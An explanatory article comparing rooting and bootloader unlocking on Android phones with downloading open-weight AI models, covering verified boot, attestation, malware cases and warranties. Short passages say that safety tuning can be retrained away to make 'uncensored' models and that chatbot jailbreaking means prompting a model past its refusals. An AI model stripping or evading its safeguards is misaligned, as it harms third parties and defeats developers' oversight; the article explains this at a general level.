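# Rooted phones and open-weight AI models: user control, removed safeguards and who bears the risk

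## What are rooting, bootloader unlocking and open-weight AI models?

Rooting an Android phone means gaining the administrator rights over its operating system that manufacturers normally withhold from owners. People often begin by unlocking the bootloader, the small program that starts the phone and controls which operating system it can load. An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Phone owners have been rooting Android devices since 2008. Open-weight language models are more recent, and by late 2026 the best of them trail the best commercial systems by a few months. Someone who roots a phone or runs an open-weight model takes over control that the maker would otherwise keep, and may lose some of the maker's protections.

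### What owners change on a phone

Android runs on Linux, an operating system core that gives ordinary accounts limited rights and one account, called root, nearly unlimited rights. The technology site How-To Geek compares root to the Administrator user in Windows. Android treats each app as a separate user, so one app cannot normally read another's files. According to the Android Open Source Project's *System and kernel security*, only the core of the system and a small set of services run with root rights by default. On a rooted phone, the owner can also grant these rights to apps, usually through a manager app that asks for approval each time. The owner can then delete preinstalled software, back up the whole system or change how fast the processor runs.

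Unlocking a phone's bootloader makes it possible to install a different operating system or gain root rights, but does neither by itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* explains that most Android phones ship with the bootloader locked so that an attacker cannot compromise them by installing a new system. A locked phone starts only software with a valid signature, which it checks through a process called verified boot. An unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts even if the signature is missing, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*. Unlocking also erases the owner's data, because otherwise anyone who picked up the phone could install their own system and look for that data.

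With the bootloader unlocked, the owner can install another operating system. The best-known is LineageOS, a version of Android that volunteers maintain. LineageOS works without root rights, and users who want them have to add them separately.

Sideloading and SIM unlocking get confused with rooting and bootloader unlocking, but require neither. Sideloading means installing apps from outside the official store, which Android allows through its ordinary settings. On iPhones, "jailbreaking" covers getting around several of Apple's restrictions together, including the limits on where apps come from and on administrator rights. Removing a SIM lock only lets a phone work with another carrier, and the phone can still be unable to run any operating system except the manufacturer's. Boulton (2008) explained in *Google Releases SIM-Unlocked Android Phone for $399* that network providers use SIM locks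 to tie phones to particular networks and countries.

Users can gain root rights by officially unlocking the phone or by exploiting a software flaw. When the news site Engadget announced in December 2010 that someone had "rooted" Google's new Nexus S, the Google engineer Kralevich (2010) objected to using the same word for both. In *It's not "rooting", it's openness*, he wrote that Google had designed the phone to accept custom operating systems, whereas rooting traditionally meant "the active exploitation of a known security hole". His distinction did not catch on, and Google's own documentation now discusses both methods as rooting, but the difference matters in practice. Official unlocking protects the data on the phone by wiping it first. The Android Open Source Project warns that root access through a software flaw can bypass this protection. A malicious app can also exploit the same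 flaw.

### From developer phones to official unlocking

The first Android phone, the HTC Dream, went on sale in the United States in autumn 2008 as the T-Mobile G1. Owners soon discovered that it passed whatever they typed on its keyboard to a hidden command line with root access. Google fixed the bug in November. A hobbyist who went by JesusFreke then began distributing modified versions of the system that restored root access.

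On 5 December 2008 Google offered a legitimate alternative, the Android Dev Phone 1, a G1 with no SIM lock and a bootloader that accepted unsigned systems. It cost $399, plus a $25 developer registration fee. Hackaday (2008), a site for hardware hobbyists, pointed out that buyers would not have to worry about security patches removing their root access. Google said the phone was not meant for ordinary consumers, who would use it "at their own risk".

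The distinction between developers and consumers did not last long. Google had already sold the Nexus One to the public when it made it the new developer phone in August 2010, at $529. The Android Developers Blog's *Nexus One Developer Phone* (2010) recommended it to people who wanted to experiment with modified versions of Android, and as a nice everyday phone.

The hobbyists had organised themselves by then. JesusFreke stopped work in August 2009 and directed his users to CyanogenMod, a modified version of Android by Stefanie Jane, known online as Cyanogen. Many of its contributors came from the XDA Developers forum, and by March 2015 it had over 50 million users, according to some reports. A company that set out to commercialise the project shut down its services in 2016, and volunteers continued developing the code as LineageOS, which ran on about 4.5 million devices in 2025. Both figures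 are inexact because the projects let users choose whether to report their phones.

Kralevich had argued that official unlocking would be good for security, because enthusiasts without a legitimate way in from carriers and manufacturers would look for holes that his team then had to close. Sony Ericsson opened an unlocking service in 2011 and Motorola a limited one in 2012. But Huawei stopped giving out unlock codes in 2018, LG closed its service at the end of 2021, Asus shut down its unlocking servers in 2023, and Samsung removed the option with its One UI 8 software in 2025. Google, Sony, Fairphone and Nothing still allow unlocking on at least some models. How-To Geek notes that some of the original reasons for rooting have also gone, because Google has built features that once required it into Android, such as screenshots and support for private networks.

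### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is largely multiplication and addition, and its inputs are the text and a set of numbers called weights. The program that does the arithmetic is fairly generic, and differences in what two models of the same design can do come almost entirely from their weights.

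Training sets these numbers automatically. They start at random values, and the training program then runs the model through an enormous quantity of text. For each passage, the program calculates the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. After a very large number of these steps, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

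Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a finished model and changes its weights with new material. It can be a large job. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, by further training its earlier Kimi K3. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the technology site IT Home, that Moonshot used reinforcement learning covering hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever scored well.

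Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. The developer may supply examples of good answers and refusals, or have people or other models score the model's answers and reward the better ones. Both methods change the model's weights, and anyone who has those weights can train them again, whether to improve the model's Icelandic or to make it stop refusing. Users call a model retrained to stop refusing "uncensored", a contested term because it treats every refusal as censorship.

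### Using a closed model and running an open one

A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or online interface. The provider chooses which version runs, can filter or record what users send and receive, and can close an account or retire the model. Users of an open-weight model can keep their own copy and run it without contacting the developer, who cannot withdraw that copy.

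Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available in both forms. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot put the model online on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, people could use it only as they would a closed model. Moonshot had a commercial reason to release the weights. When it launched Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers, and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Krywko (2026) argued in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines.

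Some open-weight models that people can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they still need 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 observed that a home computer with a consumer graphics card has almost no chance of running it. Most people who use the largest open-weight models will therefore do so through a hosting company, which can set its own rules. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, so a good home machine can run it.

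"Open-weight" also implies less openness than "open source" usually does. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data private and attaching conditions to the weights' use. The research group Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B as open for restricted use only and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as open for unrestricted use.

The word "jailbreaking" causes some confusion because it means different things for chatbots and phones. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually means using a prompt to trick it into answering something it would normally refuse. The model's weights don't change, so the next user meets the same refusals. Jailbreaking an iPhone alters the phone's software, so the closest equivalent in AI is fine-tuning a downloaded model, which doesn't require tricking the model.

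### How close open-weight models are to closed ones

Unlocking a phone leaves the user with the same phone, but choosing an open-weight model over a closed one usually means getting a less capable system. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

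Open models' lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. For earlier releases, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady narrowing. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

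Other measures show open models further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after January 2025, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. A plausible explanation is that developers of open models tune more heavily towards the public tests. A single model's ranking also varies between measures. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index, but Kimi came thirteenth on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in people's real tasks. Three months is therefore probably near the low end for the overall gap. That gap also covers only released models, and Raschka cautions that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

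### The comparison as three claims

A developer who publishes a model's weights does roughly what Google did with the Dev Phone 1. Both provide the product already unlocked, so nobody has to find a flaw to get in. The comparison between the two practices consists of three claims, and some may be true even if others are false.

1. **The user gains control.** A phone owner can replace the operating system and decide which apps get root rights. The holder of a model's weights can run it privately, retrain it, and keep using a version that its developer has abandoned. How much of this control is real depends on the hardware and skill that a person has.

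2. **The user gives up protection.** Unlocking a phone switches off a check on its software at once. Downloading a model leaves the provider's filters and monitoring behind, but the safety tuning comes along in the weights and stays there until somebody trains it away.

3. **The user is the one who accepts the risk.** Google's warning to buyers of the Dev Phone 1 took this for granted, and for a phone it is a reasonable starting point, since the data and the warranty at stake are mostly the owner's. It is much less obvious for a model that will no longer refuse to help with an attack on someone else.

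## What does a locked bootloader protect, and what does unlocking change?

A locked bootloader stops a phone from starting an operating system that someone has altered or replaced without approval. It is part of a series of checks, from the chip to the operating system, that run each time the phone starts. Unlocking it removes this protection, but the earlier checks still run and secure hardware still guards the phone's encryption keys. On some phones, the owner can install another operating system and lock the bootloader again, which restores most of the protection.

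### How a locked phone starts

Each check depends on a digital signature. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into the phone. Before releasing a piece of software, the manufacturer calculates its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with the private key. The phone can confirm the signature with the public key, but nobody can use that key to make a new signature.

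The key that all the checks start from is the root of trust, and it must be stored where no software can overwrite it. *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (Kannisto, 2024) describes how Qualcomm's phone chips do this. The chip's first program is in read-only memory, so nobody can alter it after manufacture. The phone's manufacturer stores a hash of its public key certificate in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that can't be reset once they are set. Because the first program can never change, Qualcomm limits it to loading, checking and running the next one.

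Johnson (2018), in *Qualcomm's Chain of Trust*, an article for the LineageOS project, follows the start-up from there:

1. The first program checks the signature on a second bootloader and runs it.
2. The second bootloader starts the processor cores and memory, along with a secure environment that runs separately from Android. It then checks and runs the Android bootloader.
3. The Android bootloader is the one that owners lock and unlock. It checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and runs it.
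4. The rest of Android then starts, and the kernel checks its files as the phone reads them.

The kernel has to work this way because the system files are too large to check all at once. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, the phone loads small items, such as the kernel, in full and compares their hashes with the signed ones. For large areas of storage, it uses a tree of hashes. Each block of data has its own hash, and groups of hashes are hashed in turn, up to a single root hash that the signature covers. To check one block, the phone needs only the few hashes between that block and the root.

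A signature alone would not stop an attacker from installing an old version of Android with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed that version too. Each version therefore carries a number, which the manufacturer raises as it fixes flaws, and the phone stores the highest number it has accepted. Under the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, a locked phone starts a version only if its number is at least as high as the stored one.

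If a check fails during start-up, the phone does not start and the owner has to repair it. If the kernel finds a bad block while the phone is running, the phone restarts at once and shows an error screen. It can then continue, but any app that tries to read the damaged data gets an error. The phone stays in this mode, which gives the owner a chance to rescue files, until it installs a new update.

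Android's startup checks have become stricter over time. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, these checks began with Android 4.4, when a phone with corrupted software showed a warning but still started. Android 7.0 stopped such phones from starting, and Android 8.0 added the protection against old versions.

This protection depends on the manufacturer keeping its private key secret. Visinescu (2024) reported in *On Almost Signing Android Builds* that consultants at the security firm NCC Group sometimes find manufacturers signing Android with private keys that are publicly known. Anyone can then sign an altered system that a locked phone will accept. The mistake is probably easy to make, because Android's build tools use a published test key unless the manufacturer substitutes its own.

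### The four boot states

The phone tells its owner the result of these checks through four colour-coded states. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* gives the recommended screens:

- **Green:** the phone is locked and the system carries the manufacturer's signature. The phone starts without any message.
- **Yellow:** the phone is locked and the system carries the signature of a key that the owner installed. The screen reports that the phone is loading a different operating system and shows the first eight digits of the key's hash. After ten seconds the phone carries on.
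- **Orange:** the phone is unlocked. The screen warns that attackers might be able to get at the data and advises: "Do not store any sensitive data on the device." The phone again carries on after ten seconds.
- **Red:** the phone has found corrupted system software, or no valid system at all. With corrupted software the owner can press a button to continue, but with no valid system the phone cannot start.

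An unlocked phone shows the same orange screen whether it runs the untouched factory system or one that an attacker has rebuilt, so the screen reveals very little about the software. The yellow screen is more useful, because an owner who knows the eight digits can notice if they change.

### Why the checks matter against remote attackers

Verified boot matters even if nobody gets hold of the phone. Much like a thief, a remote attacker who breaks in through a malicious app or web page needs to change the system and make the change last. The Android Open Source Project originally described the kernel's check as a defence against persistent rootkits, which are malicious programs that keep root privileges.

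If an attacker uses a kernel flaw to gain root rights, the malicious program runs in the phone's memory, which a restart clears. To regain those rights after a restart, the program has to alter software that runs at start-up, but on a locked phone the altered software fails its check. The attacker could try installing an older version of Android with a flaw that lets the break-in survive restarts, but the version numbers block this.

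The Madaidan's Insecurities guide *Android*, undated and written by an independent critic of rooting, says verified boot reverts the attacker's changes. This is a slight overstatement, because the phone detects altered system files and refuses to use them, but usually needs an update to replace them. Verified boot also doesn't prevent the original break-in or recover anything the attacker copied before the restart. It covers only the system software, so a malicious app that the owner installed, which is stored with the owner's data, will still be there after a restart, though without root rights unless it can exploit the flaw again.

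A locked bootloader and encryption together protect the data on a stolen phone. A thief cannot install a system that skips the lock screen, because the phone will not start it, and unlocking the bootloader first would erase the data. The thief therefore has to guess the PIN. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 17 require the PIN check to run in an isolated environment, with a wait of at least 30 seconds between attempts after the tenth failure. From the thirtieth failure, the minimum wait doubles with every ten further failures, up to a day. With these waits, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 27 years.

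### What unlocking switches off

On an unlocked phone, the Android bootloader accepts a system signed by anyone or not signed at all. It also no longer has to compare version numbers, so it will start old versions with known flaws.

If the owner unlocks the bootloader and changes nothing else, Android's other defences remain, so apps still cannot read one another's files and the data is still encrypted. But the owner can no longer be sure that these defences are the ones the manufacturer installed. Someone who borrows the phone for a few minutes could install an altered system that records the PIN the next time the owner types it. This is a more realistic danger than a thief reading the data straight away, since the thief would still need the PIN.

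Malicious software should not be able to unlock the bootloader by itself. Android's rules require the owner to confirm the change physically, and the recommended confirmation screen selects "Don't unlock" by default and cancels after 30 seconds without a response. The phone must also store the lock setting where the bootloader can detect tampering by software running in Android.

When the owner unlocks the bootloader, the phone erases the owner's data, including the keys that decrypt it. It does the same when the owner locks the bootloader again. The Android Open Source Project gives the example of someone who buys a used development phone. Locking the bootloader erases anything the previous owner left in the data area. If the phone then starts without a warning, the buyer can be confident that the system is the manufacturer's.

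### What rooting adds

Unlocking affects what happens as the phone starts, whereas rooting affects what apps can do while it runs. Android separates apps by running each as a different user, and Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) shows the telephone and Wi-Fi services running as separate users too. A further set of rules, called SELinux, limits what each process can do, including the few services with root rights.

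Rooting gives selected apps rights that no ordinary part of the system has. According to Madaidan's Insecurities, only around six processes run as root on a typical phone, SELinux restricts all of them, and "completely unrestricted root is found nowhere". The guide is also sceptical of manager apps that ask the owner before granting root, because an attacker could trick the owner into tapping the wrong button, fake the tap, or take over an app that already has permission. These arguments are based on how Android works, not on measurements of how often such attacks happen, but the reasoning is sound, because every approved app, and the software that displays the approval request, gives an attacker another possible way to gain control of the phone.

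Encryption gives little protection against an app with root rights, because the phone decrypts files for use once its owner has entered the PIN. The app can then generally read another app's messages.

### What stays protected on an unlocked phone

Android's verified boot begins with the Android bootloader, and the chip has its own checks for everything before that. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, part of the documentation for the open-source bootloader U-Boot, states that the bootloader's own integrity is out of scope. Johnson describes the lock as a setting in the Android bootloader, the last bootloader to run. The first program and the second bootloader don't depend on the lock, so they keep checking signatures after the owner unlocks the phone. However, Johnson notes that in 2018 some manufacturers had not set the fuse that turns on these early checks.

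The most important protected part is the secure environment, which runs on the phone's main processor with its own small operating system and handles PIN checks, fingerprints and encryption keys. Google's paper describes Android as "untrusted" relative to the secure environment. The hardware prevents Android, including its kernel, from reading the secure environment's memory or the secrets in the chip's fuses. An app with root rights may be able to use a key through the secure environment, for example to sign something, but it cannot copy the key. The owner cannot replace the secure environment's software either. Qualcomm's chips require that software to be signed by both Qualcomm and the phone's manufacturer.

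The evidence is more mixed for the radio. Kannisto treats the modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network, as a separate security domain within Qualcomm's chips, with access controls between the domains. But the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity*, from the Android 9 rules, strongly recommended, and did not require, that a separate radio chip check its own software at every stage. Under the Android 17 rules, phones "should" block old versions of modem software, but this is not a requirement either. An unlocked phone's radio software is therefore often protected, but this depends on the model.

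### Locking the phone again with the owner's key

Some phones let the owner add a second root of trust. The owner installs a public key while the bootloader is unlocked, then locks the bootloader again. The phone will then start systems signed with either the manufacturer's private key or the private key that matches the owner's public key. All other checks still apply, including the one on version numbers. Google's Pixel phones have offered this since the Pixel 2, and their documentation states that the "only" difference is which root of trust the phone uses.

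To prevent misuse, the Android Open Source Project requires that only the end user, not the factory or a shop, can install the key. The user must physically confirm the installation. The phone must store the key where it can detect tampering, and must show the yellow screen at every start. Without that screen, a dishonest seller could install an operating system that spies on the buyer, lock the bootloader and sell the phone as new.

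The owner of such a phone can replace everything from the kernel upwards and still be protected against lasting changes by anyone else. Control and protection conflict only when nobody but the manufacturer can approve software. Few people who replace the operating system sign their own. Most install one from a project such as GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, along with that project's public key. They then rely on the project instead of Google to guard the private key and publish updates promptly.

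Manufacturers do not have to offer this option, and many alternative systems don't support it. Madaidan's Insecurities criticizes most of them for disabling verified boot and weakening other protections. A phone locked with an altered system and no matching key will probably not start. A valid signature shows only that the key's holder approved the system. An owner could sign a badly made system, or one with root access built in, and the phone would start it.

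### Attestation and fuses

The coloured screens show the phone's state only to the person holding it. An app or a distant service cannot rely on Android to report whether the bootloader is locked, because an altered system could send a false report. With attestation, the secure hardware reports the bootloader's state instead.

The app asks the secure hardware to create a new key. The hardware returns a certificate that describes the key and the state of the phone, and signs it with another key that Android cannot read. The service follows the chain of signatures back to a known Google key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the certificate includes the root of trust the phone used, whether the bootloader is locked, and one of four results: Verified, SelfSigned, Unverified or Failed. These correspond to green, yellow, orange and red. The certificate has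 no entry for whether the phone is rooted.

The service should check the attestation certificate on its own server. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Key Attestation* (2016) warns that a check on the phone itself may be inaccurate if the phone is rooted. Attestation can distinguish a phone locked with its owner's key from an unlocked one. Each service decides how to respond, though, and some banking and payment apps won't run.

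Owners can use attestation too. The service attestation.app lets one phone check another, or checks a phone on a regular schedule and sends an email if something is wrong. It records the phone's details on first use and compares later results with them.

Attestation reports the phone's current state, so a Pixel will report Verified if its owner restores the factory system and locks the bootloader again. Some manufacturers also keep a permanent record. Samsung phones with the Knox security system have a fuse that blows when someone installs modified system software. Relocking the bootloader does not restore the fuse, and certain Samsung features stay disabled permanently. Johnson describes a similar fuse on Motorola phones, which must blow before the phone will unlock. Blowing it ends the warranty.

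### One phone in four conditions

The table follows one Pixel phone through four conditions. In the last, the owner has rooted it after unlocking the bootloader.

| | Locked as sold | Locked with owner's key | Unlocked | Unlocked and rooted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at start-up | No warning (green) | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| Signature the system needs | Manufacturer's | Manufacturer's or owner's | None | None |
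| Old versions with known flaws | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checks on early bootloaders | On | On | On | On |
| Keys in secure hardware | Android cannot copy them | Android cannot copy them | Android cannot copy them | Android cannot copy them |
| Apps with root rights | None | None, unless the signed system allows them | None | Those the owner approves |
| Attestation result | Locked, Verified | Locked, SelfSigned | Unlocked, Unverified | Unlocked, Unverified |

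Suppose a malicious app exploits a flaw to gain root rights, then alters a system file so that the app runs with those rights every time the phone starts. On the phone as sold, the altered file no longer matches its hash, so the phone refuses to use it. The attacker could change the stored hashes to match, but would need the manufacturer's private key to sign them. With the owner's key installed, the result is the same, except that the attacker could also sign the hashes with a stolen copy of the owner's private key.

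On the unlocked phone, the attacker can change the file and the hashes together. The phone then shows the same orange screen the owner has seen since unlocking it and starts normally. On the rooted phone, the attacker may not even need the flaw, because getting the owner to approve the wrong app could be enough.

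## What do owners of unlocked phones risk, lose and gain?

Attackers have broken into thousands of modified phones at least twice, using the iKee worm in 2009 and in the KeyRaider thefts of 2015. Both attacks affected only jailbroken iPhones. It is harder to establish how often criminals succeed against rooted phones today, because most of the figures come from companies that sell phone security. Owners of unlocked phones can also lose repair cover for damage caused by their changes, and some apps, including banking apps, won't run on them. In return, owners can keep an old phone up to date, remove software they don't want and examine what their apps do.

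### How many phones are rooted

Rooting is now rare. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites a figure from Google's SafetyNet checking service that 5.6% of active Android devices were rooted in 2017, including those rooted by malware. Later figures are much lower, but they come from security companies that each see a different group of phones.

Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) covers the phones of its customers, including businesses that manage their employees' devices. Talsec's *Apps Security Threats Report 2025* (2025) covers 366 million devices running apps whose developers had added Talsec's free security software. Taylor's *2025 Mobile Security Roundup* covers phones that people checked with a spyware scanner from the firm Certo, which recorded 583,039 scans in 2025.

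| Source | Rooted Android phones | Jailbroken iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| Zimperium | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Taylor | 0.28% | 0.67% |
| Talsec, both kinds together | 0.023% (Latin America) to 0.294% (North America) | |

The two figures for iPhones differ by a factor of about 17, so the result depends heavily on whose phones a company sees. People who scan a phone for spyware often suspect tampering, while many employers ban jailbroken phones. All three companies also miss phones whose owners have hidden the changes. As a rough check, the 4.5 million devices that ran LineageOS in 2025 would be about 0.2% of the two billion Android devices that Google counted in 2018. About one Android phone in 300 is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2025, but the true share could be somewhat higher or much lower.

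It is unclear whether rooting is still declining. Taylor found that the share of rooted Android phones in Certo's scans was 0.14% in 2023 and had doubled by 2025, while the share of jailbroken iPhones fell by more than half in 2025. Certo's samples differ too much from Google's 2017 data to show how steep the earlier decline was.

### The iKee worm

In 2009 every iPhone shipped with the same root password. This did little harm on an unmodified phone, because nobody could log in with it. But many people who jailbroke their iPhones also ran a service that allowed logins from other computers, and left the password unchanged. Anyone who found such a phone on the network could take full control of it.

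A hacker in the Netherlands did this at the start of November 2009. His message told owners that their phones were insecure and asked €4.95 for instructions on securing them. *What lessons can be learned from the iPhone worms?* (Willis, 2009) reported that he apologised the same day and posted the instructions free of charge. *Implications of Social and Organizational Structure in Large-Scale Malware Pandemics* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2010) gave a less favourable account, in which the hacker was a teenager who had to pay his victims back.

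Days later an Australian programmer, Ashley Towns, released iKee, a worm that spread from iPhone to iPhone. It replaced the owner's wallpaper with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley and switched off the remote login service. It did not change the password, so the phone became vulnerable again if the owner turned the service back on. Porras and colleagues at the research institute SRI International give an estimate of 21,000 infected phones within about a week.

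On 18 November a Dutch internet provider spotted a criminal version, iKee.B. Each infected phone contacted a server in Lithuania every five minutes for new instructions, and searched for more victims on networks in Australia and four European countries. Porras and colleagues found code in the program for copying all the owner's text messages, which its author had disabled. They also cite reports that the server sent customers of the Dutch bank ING to a fake website that collected their account details. The server went offline shortly after the outbreak.

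People disagreed at the time about who was to blame. Willis asked whether it was Apple, for using one password on every phone, the makers of jailbreaking tools, or the owners. One reader replied that no jailbreaking tool he knew of installed the login service and owners had to add it themselves. If he was right, jailbreaking alone did not expose a phone to iKee, but it let owners make a mistake that Apple's restrictions had prevented. At least 21,000 owners apparently made it.

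### The KeyRaider thefts

KeyRaider, malware for jailbroken iPhones, reached its victims through software they had chosen to install. In July 2015, members of WeipTech, an amateur group from the Chinese Apple fan site Weiphone, began investigating reports of app purchases account holders had not made. They found a server with 225,941 records of Apple account names and passwords. *KeyRaider*, an analysis by Palo Alto Networks, the security company that worked with the group, traced the malware to Weiphone's own collection of add-ons for jailbroken iPhones, where any registered user could upload software.

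The infected add-ons offered features such as game cheats and ad removal. Once installed, the malware intercepted data the phone sent to Apple's app store and copied the login details. Add-ons from one uploader accounted for over two-thirds of the stolen accounts. The thieves used the accounts to supply two other add-ons, downloaded about 20,000 times, which let people get paid apps for free and charged the victims. One victim also reported that his phone was locked and displayed a message telling him to make contact.

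KeyRaider probably had thousands of victims at the least. The server that stored its stolen data held 5,841 certificates taken from infected phones, and only some versions of the malware collected these. The usual headline figure of 225,000 stolen accounts is best treated as an upper limit for that server. The investigators copied about half the records before the server's operator noticed them, and tested only some of the passwords. Lookout (2015), another security company, noted that some of the accounts might have come from elsewhere.

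Governments were also interested in jailbroken phones. The Next Web (2015) reported that Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, had been collecting information from people with jailbroken iPhones.

### Rooting tools that put owners at risk

An owner who roots a phone has to trust whoever wrote the rooting tool. In November 2013 the XDA Developers forum banned a popular one-click tool called KingoRoot because of concerns about the information it collected during rooting. Four years later, malware called ZNIU used KingoRoot and a flaw in the Linux kernel to root phones without their owners' consent. KingoRoot's makers withdrew the tool in June 2026.

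Rooting tools made in good faith can also have dangerous flaws. Zimperium's *The Root(ing) Of All Evil* (2025) reports that nearly every rooting tool the company analysed had at least one critical vulnerability at some point. In an early version of one tool, for example, a malicious app could pose as the manager app and obtain root rights without the owner's approval. Zimperium sells software that detects rooting tools, so it has an interest in making them look bad, though it credits the developers of another tool with strengthening their protection. Other programmers can check the flaws it describes in specific versions, but its claim about nearly every tool is harder to verify.

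### How much more malware rooted phones have

Zimperium compared the threats it detected per device on rooted and ordinary phones between October 2023 and October 2024. On rooted phones, malware attacks were 3.5 times as frequent, detections of compromised apps 12 times, "system compromise" 250 times, and file system changes about 3,000 times.

The largest of these numbers are probably the least useful, because rooting usually involves altering the system or weakening its restrictions, and a scanner that looks for such changes will find them on a rooted phone that nobody has attacked. Google ran into the same problem and in 2018 began counting rooting apps separately if people had installed them knowingly. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reports that these and other "user-wanted" apps that weaken security made up 0.11% of installations from outside the official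 store.

The figure for malware is more meaningful, but rooting may not be the cause. People who root their phones probably install more apps from outside the official store, which is risky on any phone. Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only its store in 2018, and about eight times as often on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google counted affected devices while Zimperium counted threats per device, but a difference in where people get their apps could still be enough to explain a ratio of 3.5.

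Attackers sometimes root a phone themselves. Google reported that large families of malware had once exploited flaws to root phones, and that improvements to Android were making this harder. Taylor warns that someone installing spyware may root a phone without the owner's knowledge. A survey that finds more malware on rooted phones will include these cases, even though the owners did not expose themselves to malware by rooting their phones.

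Security companies' figures in general also warrant caution. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), a study of how unwanted apps reach Android devices, notes that the industry's yearly reports count detections rather than devices, so one badly infected phone can count many times. Estimates of infection rates also used to differ enormously. *The Company You Keep* (2013) cites a press release estimating that 32.8 million Android devices worldwide were infected in 2012, or about 4.3% of those in use. The only independent estimate before that study was below 0.0009%, for the United States. Different countries and definitions could explain some of this gap, but surely not a factor of more than 4,000.

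The evidence that rooting makes infection more likely is suggestive at best without a test that compares rooted and ordinary phones of the same age whose owners get their apps from the same places. The evidence that rooting makes an infection worse is much stronger, because it is based on how phones work and on the example of KeyRaider. On an unmodified iPhone, a game cheat cannot read the password that the owner types into Apple's store.

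### What happens to the warranty

Manufacturers' terms are often stricter than their repair practice. A Motorola representative quoted by How-To Geek confirmed that unlocking the bootloader of the 2015 Moto X Pure voided the warranty, but said Motorola would still repair an unrelated physical fault, such as a failed speaker or volume button, if the phone showed no sign of abuse. This applied only in the United States. Google warned owners of older Nexus phones that unlocking would void the warranty, but softened this to "may" on later ones.

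In How-To Geek's experience, companies usually repair an obvious hardware fault without asking about software. They are less helpful if a phone shows another operating system's logo and then fails to start, or if the owner has run the processor so fast that it overheated. The site had its own rooted phones repaired, and recommends restoring the original software before sending a phone in. Restoring it will not hide the change on phones with a fuse that records it, such as Samsung's. The advice dates from the Nexus era and rests on a few people's experience, so it is a weak guide to what a particular manufacturer will do now.

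Consumer law limits which warranty claims a company can refuse. In the United States, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 generally prohibits a company from making its written warranty depend on the buyer using a particular brand of part or service. Under the Federal Trade Commission's interpretation, the company may refuse to cover damage caused by an outside part or service, but it must be able to show that the part or service was the cause. The rule fits spare parts and independent repairs better than a replacement operating system, so it is less certain to protect someone who has unlocked a phone. If it does apply, Motorola's promise about speakers and volume buttons is close to what the law already requires.

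European Union law is clearer on this point, mainly because it gives the buyer rights against the shop. Under the 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, the seller is liable for at least two years for faults that were present at delivery. If a fault appears in the first year, the law normally presumes that it was present at delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. Member states can extend this presumption to two years. The directive has no exception for unlocked or rooted phones, so a seller refusing a claim during this period has to show that the fault arose after delivery, for example because of the owner's changes. After this period, the buyer has to prove that the fault was present at delivery.

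When a manufacturer says that unlocking "voids the warranty", a European owner may lose the manufacturer's voluntary guarantee but keep the claim against the seller. The guarantee is separate from the owner's rights against the seller and can carry its own conditions. However, the seller is not liable for a fault that results only from the owner's failure to install an update, provided the seller supplied the update with proper information. This could count against owners who have replaced the operating system, because they may have stopped installing the manufacturer's updates.

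### Apps that refuse to run

Losing access to apps is a more everyday problem, and it can start as soon as the owner unlocks the phone. Many Android developers check a phone's state with Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced SafetyNet. If the phone fails, a bank might block its whole app or only some payments. Google also let developers hide an app in the store from phones that failed the check, according to Notebookcheck's *Rooted phones may not be able to download some apps*.

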